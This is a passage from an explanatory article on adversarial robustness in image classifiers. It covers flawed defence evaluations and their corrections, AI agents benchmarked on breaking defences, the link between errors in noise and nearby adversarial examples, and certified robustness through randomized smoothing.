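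The cause was a single line in the test code, which replaced the good gradient of Sabre's processing step with the BPDA approximation, which was much worse in this case. With that line changed, accuracy under attack on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, fell below 5%. It fell to 0% when Carlini ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also 0%.

Sabre's developers accepted this result and released a new version that rounded pixel values. To give attackers a usable gradient, they included a smooth substitute for rounding, but its gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Carlini's attack on this version succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, though he had to train the network himself because the developers had not released theirs.

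A third version, which came with a trained network, rounded the values at a different point and appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini switched off the rounding while searching for adversarial examples, switched it back on to test them, and measured 0%.

The fourth version had no rounding, and the standard attack raised its accuracy to 100%. An attack that makes a classifier more accurate must be stepping in the wrong direction, so Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, which brought accuracy down to 4%.

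This account comes from Carlini, a critic of the paper, but his changes are so short that anyone with the code can check them. The paper passed review at a top conference six years after Athalye and colleagues published their warning signs. Carlini says the same conference had accepted another defence with a flawed evaluation the year before.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

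Attackers make mistakes too. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that combines two ideas. The first is based on the human eye, which is always moving and sees objects at varying sharpness. The defence makes several copies of each image at different resolutions, adds random noise and small shifts, and gives the network all the copies at once.

The second idea is to use the network's intermediate layers. If an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the signals in its earlier layers often still look like those for a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined their scores using a rule called CrossMax. It first rescales the scores so that no layer or class dominates, and then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class. An ordinary average would let one very confident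 layer decide the outcome.

They reported robust accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures were 78% and 51%, which would have been clear records. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise, such as something cat-like when the target class was "cat". This suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

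In November 2024 four researchers, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported that an adaptive attack brought the defence's accuracy close to zero. But the attack had a bug. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit on changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error, which the attackers had acknowledged the previous month.

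Fort also ran his own attack within the correct budget on a stronger version of the network, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

The attackers corrected their code and joined forces with another group that had been testing the same defence. Their new version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, shows how accuracy fell as they added each part of the attack:

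| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Leaving out CrossMax while searching for adversarial examples lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 21 points, more than any other step the attackers added after AutoAttack. Much of the apparent robustness was therefore masking. The attackers also applied an existing check for weak attacks, which alters a network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby and then counts how many the attack finds. The attack that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used found only 60%.

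These figures come from 100 test images, so each could be off by several points. The attackers also had to train the network themselves from the public code. Outside researchers could not test the larger, adversarially trained versions behind the 78% and 51% claims, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

Fort's remaining objection is that some successful attacks also fool people. When he showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of labels, most people agreed with the network that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. Two pictures and a short list are weak evidence, but his objection is consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that about a tenth of altered images no longer match their labels. If the same proportion applies here, such images explain only a small part of the drop from 62% to 11%.

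The two sides still disagree about how robust the defence is on CIFAR-100, with 14% for one network and over 20% for another. Both figures are far below the 42.66% that adversarial training had already reached.

### Corrections on the leaderboard

RobustBench has had to correct several high scores. The clearest example is MeanSparse, the add-on in the top-scoring ImageNet network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reasoned that the values a signal takes most often carry the least information, so an attacker may be able to exploit variations among them that the network doesn't need. For each group of signals, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the training images. The add-on then replaces every signal a that lies close to the mean:

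a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and otherwise a stays as it is

The constant α sets how much to flatten. Amini and colleagues add this step to a finished network and choose α so that robust accuracy rises while standard accuracy stays about the same.

Within the flattened range, the output doesn't depend on the input, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues knew this, because it kept them from simply training a network with the add-on in place. The zero gradients also hamper AutoAttack. RobustBench reports a lower score for the defence under an attack that uses BPDA to get past the flat sections.

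Two of the corrected RobustBench entries use MeanSparse. A third, from 2021, adds a component called a neural ODE, which is meant to pull disturbed signals back to a stable point. All three build on networks that RobustBench also lists separately:

| Add-on | AutoAttack score | Score after correction | Original network without the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (on the 2024 record-holder) | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
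| MeanSparse (on a 2023 network) | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In each case, the corrected score is lower than the original network's, so the whole reported gain disappears. The MeanSparse abstract still claims a 75.28% record.

### Could AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. AI agents may change that, because they can read code, write an attack and revise it after seeing the result.

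In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 51 real implementations of defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it more than halved the classifier's accuracy. Claude Opus 4, then a leading model, broke 79% of the course exercises and 30% of the real defences. When a defence counted as broken if any of several agents succeeded, the figures rose to 87% and 37%.

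The agents did worse on the real defences largely because research code is messy. In an earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent broke 21% of them. It often failed before it could start the attack, because it could not run the defence in a usable form or get a gradient from it. When it got a gradient that did not help the attack, it never found out why. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a programming toolkit.

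These figures are for models from early and mid-2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. According to *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help have invented attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 earlier methods. The agents did much worse without those methods to build on, but many attacks on image classifiers have been published too.

People also have trouble running the code. Carlini and colleagues identified 211 distinct defences with public code, but could get the code to work for only 46 papers. Most of the rest still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, so outsiders can't easily find out whether those defences are flawed.

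### Who has a reason to check?

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attacks more than defences. In 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, Zhang counted 644 cited papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio averaged 2.15 in a further set of surveys and was 4.64 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

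Zhang's explanation is that attacks are easier to publish than defences. An attack paper only has to show one failure, perhaps under favourable conditions, while a defence paper implicitly claims that no attack works against it. A defence also has to preserve the classifier's accuracy and speed, and a later attack can refute it. Eykholt and colleagues similarly complained about double standards.

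The ratios are a rough guide at best. They depend on which reviews Zhang chose, and those cover many subjects besides image classifiers. The most lopsided reviews covered particular kinds of attack, so they would naturally cite mostly attack papers. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which published all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, Zhang's sample has slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

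The larger problem may be that few people gain from checking a defence. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attackers tend to wait until they can break eight or ten at once and draw a general lesson. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences refuted this way, but their search found 1,652 papers that might describe a defence. Many of the other defences have probably never faced a serious adaptive attack from an outsider. More rewards for defence papers would not help unless reviewers also demanded better tests.

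### How much does bad testing explain?

Bad testing explains why so many apparent breakthroughs failed when others tested them, but not why well-tested defences improve so slowly. The network from Mądry and colleagues scored 47% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it and 44.04% under AutoAttack, and RobustBench lists no lower figure for it today. Later networks' scores are similarly stable. For eleven of those on RobustBench, all trained adversarially, the developers added another strong attack to AutoAttack, and this lowered robust accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.13 percentage points.

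Better tests would also not raise the record robust accuracy, because a stronger attack can only lower it. Some current scores may still be slightly too high. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of testing methods, Talluri (2026) cites evidence that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain settings, and cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The review also reports that defences which clean images with a diffusion model collapsed once attackers calculated the gradients correctly.

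Bad testing could have slowed progress by drawing researchers towards ideas that only seemed to work. Nobody has measured how much time they lost. But dozens of the networks on RobustBench use adversarial training, so it got plenty of attention, and its progress still slowed after 2020.

A faulty test can also make researchers give up on a good idea. According to the corrected study of "Ensemble everything everywhere", faulty testing led researchers to dismiss adversarial training before Mądry and colleagues took it up again.

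## Are classifiers simply too sensitive to noise?

One explanation for adversarial examples is that classifiers make mistakes on noisy images. Images have thousands of dimensions, so even a classifier that rarely errs on noisy versions of an image can misclassify one very close to the original. If this explanation is right, adversarial examples need no special cause, and they will disappear only when classifiers almost never misclassify noisy images.

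### Small changes that add up

The geometry is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class according to whether the total is above or below zero:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here d is the number of pixel values and b is a constant. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value moves the score by only 0.0003. But the attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes then push the score the same way and together move it by 0.96. If each value instead goes up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.017.

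The ratio between these two movements is √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. The result is the same for straight-line distance: a change aligned with the weights moves the score about √d times as far as a change of the same length in a random direction.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that deep networks fail because they are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". Developers choose building blocks that behave linearly over wide ranges of input, since these make a network easier to train. The most common one, the ReLU, passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack described earlier, is the ideal attack on a linear score and also fools large networks.

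*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved a version of the √d gap for linear classifiers. It compared the length of random noise that a classifier can withstand almost every time with the average distance to the decision boundary. If "almost every time" means 99%, the theorem puts the noise length at between 17 and 59 times that distance for an image with 3,072 values.

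They also found that classifiers with curved boundaries can be harder to fool. In telling handwritten 4s from 5s, the average distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example was 0.08 for a linear classifier and 0.32 for the most flexible one they tried. The average distance to the closest image of the other digit was 0.72, so even the flexible classifier was much easier to fool than it had to be.

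### Networks bend, but their boundaries are nearly flat

Deep networks are not linear overall, and there is direct evidence against the strict form of the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides the space of images into many regions and is exactly linear within each. If linearity were the cause, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a path in the attack direction crosses into a new region more often than a path in a random direction.

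Attacks with many steps also show that the loss curves within the perturbation budget. If the score were exactly linear and there were only two classes, one step of the fast gradient sign method would already be the best possible attack. But twenty steps lowered the robust accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues by about ten points more than one step did.

However, a network's output can bend many times without its decision boundary bending much, and the √d gap depends only on the boundary. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the earlier proof to any classifier whose boundary is flat enough near the image. They also considered an attacker who can freely combine m randomly chosen directions in the space of images but can use no others. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall, so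 if m is 1% of d, it is only about ten times as long.

They measured this on four networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, giving the attacker between a quarter and a hundredth of the directions. On average, the measured lengths were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, a close fit given that the formula includes nothing about the particular network. Random noise corresponds to a single direction, where the predicted factor is nearly 400 for ImageNet. The proof requires a flatter boundary as the number of directions falls, so these measurements don't establish whether the formula holds for random noise.

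### Working out the distance from the error rate

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked what a classifier's mistakes in noise imply about the distance to the nearest error, rather than how much noise the classifier can withstand.

Gaussian noise of strength σ adds a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. Now suppose that the boundary near a correctly classified image is a flat plane at distance D, and that everything beyond the plane is an error. The error set is then a half-space, and the error rate follows in four steps:

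1. Noise causes an error only if it carries the image more than D towards the plane. Movement parallel to the plane makes no difference.
2. The part of the noise that points towards the plane follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the space has.
3. The error rate μ is therefore the chance that a number drawn from this curve exceeds D. With Φ(t) for the chance that a standard bell-curve number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t, this is μ = Φ(−D/σ).
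4. Solving for the distance gives D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues give an example with an error rate of 1% under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 2.33σ, or about 0.23. The noisy images are much further away, because small changes to thousands of values add up to a typical length of σ√d, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10. A classifier that gets 99 out of 100 noisy copies right at that distance still has an error about 24 times closer, well within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

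The effect depends on the number of dimensions. With only three, the same noise would typically be 0.17 long, so the noisy copies would usually be closer to the image than the nearest error is.

The formula also fits the linear classifier for 4s and 5s. Its images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values, and random changes of length 0.97 gave it a 1% error rate. That corresponds to σ = 0.97/28, or about 0.035, so the formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.081 away. Fawzi and colleagues had measured 0.08.

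### What holds for any classifier

The half-space model assumes a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a 1975 theorem that needs no such assumption. It is related to the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. For Gaussian noise, the corresponding shape is a half-space. Of all error sets that the noise hits with probability μ, a half-space has the fewest points close to it.

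In symbols, let E be any error set and x a noisy copy of an image, with noise of strength σ. For every distance r:

P(x is within r of E) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. So if a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and more than 99% are within 0.5. A different network or training method can raise these limits only by lowering the error rate in noise.

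The theorem is about noisy images, but an attacker normally starts from a clean one. Suppose a classifier is right within 5.7 of a particular image and wrong beyond that. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies land beyond that distance, so the theorem applies and most noisy copies are close to an error. But the clean image is 5.7 away from the nearest error rather than 0.23.

A low error rate on noisy images doesn't guarantee that the clean image is safe from adversarial changes. The misclassified images could form a thin needle that reaches almost to the clean image but takes up so little space that random noise almost never lands in it. Randomized smoothing, covered in the next part, obtains a guarantee by building a new classifier from the original one's predictions on noisy copies of an image.

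Whether clean images behave as the half-space model predicts is therefore a question for experiments.

### What the experiments found

Ford and colleagues tested three kinds of CIFAR-10 network: one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy copies of the images, and the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. For ImageNet, they tested an ordinary network and a noise-trained one. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which the network erred 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error within a distance of 1.

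Most images lay close to the line that the half-space model predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors further from the images than its performance in noise implied. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper bounds, and the true fit could be somewhat worse than it appears.

Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the noise strength a network could withstand and the distance to its nearest error. Training on noise did more for the first, and adversarial training did more for the second. The model predicts that the two quantities should rise together, but not that each method should favour a different one. If the error region were exactly a half-space, they would always rise in proportion.

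To test the theorem, Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. All five networks came close to the theoretical limit, so errors could not be moved much farther from the noisy images without lowering the error rate in noise. They concluded that adversarial training protects noisy images mainly by lowering that rate.

They also drew flat slices through the space of images. In many of these, an error found by random noise and one found by PGD lay in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. For example, when noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a panda photograph, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The model predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away from the photograph, and PGD found one 0.189 away. The noisy copies were typically about 31 away. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error only 0.024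 from the same photograph, so the nearest error of one kind can be much farther away than the nearest error of any kind.

One exception to the pattern shows that robustness to small changes doesn't always require robustness to noise. Mądry and colleagues also trained a network for handwritten digits, and it resists small ℓ∞ changes very well. But in noise of σ = 0.3 it was only 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When a fifth of the pixels had "pepper" noise, it was 27.5% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Digits are almost purely black and white, so the network can learn to push each pixel to the nearer extreme, which removes small changes but makes large ones worse. This method doesn't work for photographs, because their pixels take every shade in between.

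### A cheap check on defences

If the two kinds of robustness usually go together, a defence that improves only one of them deserves suspicion. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had already broken, including ones that compress the image or resize it at random. None did better in Gaussian noise than an undefended network. Adding noise and counting mistakes is easy, so the inventors could have run this check before anyone designed an adaptive attack. But the digit network shows that a sound defence can fail the check, and some noise-trained networks pass it without being robust, so failing it is only a sign that a defence may not work.

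Doing well on Gaussian noise also doesn't make a classifier dependable in general. In tests on CIFAR-10 images with everyday distortions, both noise training and adversarial training made networks worse at handling fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate.

An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. Since nobody chose the compression to fool the network, this result supports the broader claim that adversarial examples belong to a larger family of mistakes on altered images.

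### Why robustness would be slow to improve

The half-space formula also shows how quickly the demands on a classifier grow. The table gives the error rate in noise of σ = 0.1 that corresponds to each distance:

| Distance to the nearest error | Errors in noise of σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 1.0 | about 1 in 10²³ |

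Going from 0.4 to 0.5 takes a hundredfold reduction in errors, while going from 0.23 to 0.3 takes only a sevenfold reduction. The usual ℓ∞ budget can be even harder to defend against, because changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of 1.74.

Random sampling soon stops being a practical way to find such errors. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Ford and colleagues passed through them 200 times with fresh noise each time, which makes ten million noisy images. If the nearest error to each image were at a distance of 0.5, about three of the ten million would be misclassified. Training on noisy images that the network already gets right can still help by making it more confident about them, but it would almost never include the mistakes that most need correcting. PGD searches for those mistakes directly, which may be why adversarial training works better.

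But errors are this rare only in weak noise. A plane at a distance of 0.5 causes errors in 1 of 3.5 million copies at σ = 0.1 and in 2.3% of them at σ = 0.25. Training on stronger noise would make the same errors easy to find, but Ford and colleagues' results suggest that networks can't learn to handle such noise well enough. A CIFAR-10 network that they trained and tested at σ = 0.25 still got 37.8% of the noisy test images wrong.

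Weaker noise also produces many errors. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. Under the model, that rate implies an error within a distance of 0.31 from the image.

This argument makes it plausible that each gain in robustness is harder than the last, but it doesn't explain why progress slowed when it did. The same mathematics applied between 2017 and 2020, when the record was rising quickly.

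### Can a network withstand strong noise and still be easy to fool?

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, think the connection with noise is misleading. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as birds and cats. They changed each image in a straight line along the gradient until the label changed, and measured the distance this took. They then tried 2,000 random changes to the image, up to a fixed multiple of that distance, and recorded whether any changed the label.

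In a typical pair, about 90% of the test images that the network had classified correctly could be attacked. Random changes up to twice as long as the attack fooled the network on only 0.17% of those images. The share rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, it was only 2.5% and 1.4% at ten times the length. Someone who tested these networks with random noise alone could easily conclude that they were safe.

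Sutton and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance ε and the random changes come from a ball of radius δ around the image, then:

P(the label changes) ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

With d = 3,072 and noise up to ten times as long as the attack, the bound is about 1 in 10 million, so a tester would need a huge number of samples to see a single error. Sutton and colleagues also show that a gap between the classes makes errors harder to find with random changes. In a simplified model, the chance of finding an error this way shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added if a gap separates the two classes, but not if they touch.

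This is nearly the same geometry that Ford and colleagues describe, though it looks like a contradiction. In the half-space model, noise on CIFAR-10 images has to be about 24 times as long as the shortest attack to cause errors 1% of the time. The model also predicts almost no errors when the noise is only five or ten times as long.

The networks made more errors in noise than a half-space at the measured distance would allow. The half-space limits the error rate to 1 in 10 million, so 2,000 samples should have found an error for almost none of the images, but they found one for 40.57%. The simplest explanation is that the attack overestimated the distances because it searched along only one line. If the nearest error were at about 0.6 times the measured distance, a half-space would produce roughly one error in 2,000 samples of noise ten times as long as the measured distance. A curved boundary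 could also raise the error rate.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise made classifiers moderately more robust, while Sutton and colleagues found no worthwhile gain. When Sutton and colleagues added random changes of length up to 3.2 during training, the share of attackable test images rose in eight of nine class pairs, and the average length of a successful attack fell in all nine. Much stronger noise also greatly reduced accuracy.

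Sutton and colleagues counted an image as attackable if any change up to a length of 5 worked, which is ten times the usual limit, so their count could easily miss a modest improvement. The results from shorter attacks are harder to dismiss, but they have two possible explanations. The noise-trained networks may have been less robust, or their gradients may have pointed more directly at the nearest error, which would make a search along a single line more accurate. Ford and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because their multi-step attack is less likely to have this problem.

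### Random and worst-case changes compared

A larger comparison supports part of each view. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, collected 229 networks for seven datasets and tested each against both random changes and attacks. These are results for one design on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Correct under random changes up to 0.03 | Correct under random changes up to 0.12 | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
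|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | about 0% |
| On the worst of many noisy copies | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The two middle columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly when unchanged. They give the average share of random changes that leave the label correct when each pixel value may move by up to 0.03 or 0.12.

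Only the adversarially trained network has meaningful robust accuracy, although the two networks score almost the same in the 0.03 column, with 99.12% for training on noise and 99.63% for adversarial training. A rough calculation shows why random changes of this size reveal so little about robustness. If all the weights of a linear score are equally large, an attacker who uses the full budget moves the score by √(3d) standard deviations of the random movement, which is exactly 96 for CIFAR-10. Random tests of the same size would then practically never cross a boundary at the edge of the budget, or even one much closer to the image.

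Larger random changes do separate the two networks. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network stays correct 94.85% of the time and the noise-trained one 70.48%. This fits Ford and colleagues' finding that adversarial training also reduces mistakes in noise. Zhang and colleagues likewise found across their benchmark that adversarial training usually makes networks robust to random changes too, while training on random changes gives almost no robustness to attacks. They suggest there may be little practical need for methods aimed at random changes alone. However, those methods keep standard accuracy higher than adversarial training does, by about ten and six percentage points for the two in the table.

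The third row of the table shows a test of whether better sampling would help. This method draws many noisy copies of each training image and concentrates on those with the highest loss, so it looks for rare errors without using gradients. It appeared to work at first, with 41.79% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, but accuracy fell to 33.45% with twenty steps and to zero under a different attack. Training also took twice as long as adversarial training. If rare errors in noise are the problem, sampling is a very inefficient way to remove them.

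### Can low noise sensitivity be made into robustness?

Mathematicians have shown that, under strong assumptions, limiting a classifier's sensitivity to noise can help make it robust to attack. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a method for learning a classifier that is almost as accurate as the best linear one and keeps all but a small share of inputs away from its decision boundary. According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), the method fits a polynomial while limiting how much the output changes in noise, then uses a separate correction step to turn stability on average into stability under attack. The need for that extra step is consistent with the needle example, where a classifier labels almost all noisy copies of an image correctly but still makes an error very close to the image.

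The method is far from usable on images. It assumes that the data follow a smooth, single-peaked distribution, which isn't true of photographs of ten kinds of object. Its running time grows roughly like d to the power 1/ε², where ε is here the allowed excess error. For CIFAR-10 images, where d is 3,072, and an excess error of 10%, that would be about 3,072 to the power of 100.

### Why do the errors in noise remain?

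The half-space model calculates the distance to the nearest error from a classifier's error rate in noise, but it doesn't explain why that error rate is so high. That question is easier to study than why the nearest error is so close, because measuring errors in noise doesn't require finding the best attack.

On CIFAR-10, a network can learn to classify training images with heavy noise but does much worse on new ones. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noise of σ = 0.15 until it got 99.9% of the noisy training images right, but its accuracy on noisy test images was 77.5%. With barely visible noise (σ = 0.00625), the same design reached 96.0% on test images. Training on more than 50,000 images might improve accuracy on new images with heavy noise.

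On ImageNet, by contrast, a network trained with noise at σ = 0.8 classified only 65.2% of the noisy training images and 54.0% of the noisy test images correctly. That 11-point gap is smaller than the gap of nearly 16 points for a network trained and tested on clean images. The network fits even its noisy training images poorly, so more images alone would probably not be enough. It may also need to be larger or to train for longer.

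## Can noise be turned into a defence?

If a classifier's errors on noisy images mean that adversarial examples lie close to ordinary images, a classifier that copes better with noise should be harder to fool. Training on noisy images helps only a little, so researchers have tried adding noise when the network classifies an image. Randomized smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image and takes the most common answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small ℓ2 changes. Diffusion purification adds noise and then removes it before the image is classified, but it has no such guarantee. It seemed to work against changes within the usual ℓ∞ limit until better attacks fooled it much more often.

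### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing got its standard form from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts with any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g from it. The label that g gives an image is the one that f gives most often to noisy copies of that image. For Gaussian noise of strength σ, the procedure is:

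1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and note the most common label.
2. Make 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate from the count a lower limit p on the true share of copies that get the label. The limit allows for bad luck in the sampling and is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above one half, return the label together with a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

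The certified radius is:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of less than R cannot alter g's label. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With p = 0.9, R is only 0.32.

This is the half-space formula from the previous part, with p in place of 1 − μ. There it estimated the distance to the base classifier's nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. For g, it holds whatever the boundary's shape, but this doesn't extend to the base classifier, which may still have a thin region of errors close to the image. That region accounts for almost no votes, so it can't change g's label.

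### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose there are only two classes and an attacker moves the image x by δ. The noisy copies then form a cloud around x + δ instead of x. The two clouds overlap, so what f does on the old cloud limits what it can do on the new one. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case:

1. We know that f labels at least a share p of the old cloud correctly. To do as much harm as possible, f should spend its remaining errors on points that are rare in the old cloud and common in the new one.
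2. How much commoner a point is in the new cloud depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ. The worst error set is therefore everything beyond a flat plane at right angles to δ.
3. The errors fill a share 1 − p of the old cloud, so the plane lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. The new cloud's centre is closer to the plane by the length of δ. The share of the new cloud that f labels correctly is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
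5. This share is above one half, and g keeps its label, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

A classifier with exactly this flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

Much of the protection comes from the vote. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) analysed classifiers that add noise once and return the resulting label in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. They proved that an attack of length ‖δ‖ lowers accuracy by at most 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, the share of each cloud that lies outside their overlap. For σ = 0.25 and an attack of length 0.5, this bound allows a loss of 68 percentage points. With the vote, the same attack fails on every image for which p is above 97.7%.

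### What the guarantee costs

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Each result came from a classifier with a different noise strength, and the three classifiers' standard accuracies were 67%, 57% and 44% respectively.

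Larger radii need stronger noise because the number of copies limits how close p can get to 1. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only about 3.8σ. But stronger noise hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy on every image.

Smoothing is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions by pushing the vote among the copies close to even.

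Cohen and colleagues argued that smoothing turns the unsolved problem of robustness to attack into the "comparably solved" one of ordinary supervised learning. The remaining task is to train a base classifier that performs well on noisy images, which Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks showed is also hard.

### Removing the noise before classifying

A base classifier doesn't need training on noisy images if another network removes the noise first. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.5 rose from 4% to 31%, or to 33% when the denoiser was trained using the classifier's gradients.

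Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model, which is already an expert at removing Gaussian noise. In training, a diffusion model sees images that have faded by a factor √α and gained noise of variance 1 − α. To use it for smoothing, one picks the training stage with the same ratio of noise to picture:

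σ² = (1 − α)/α

An image generator normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used one large step, which was faster and gave better accuracy. They suggest that repeated steps make the denoiser fill in details that the noise has destroyed, which amounts to guessing what the picture shows before the classifier processes it.

The table gives certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii:

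| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 12.0% |
| Best of the methods before 2022 | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.8% | 57.0% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 13.1% |

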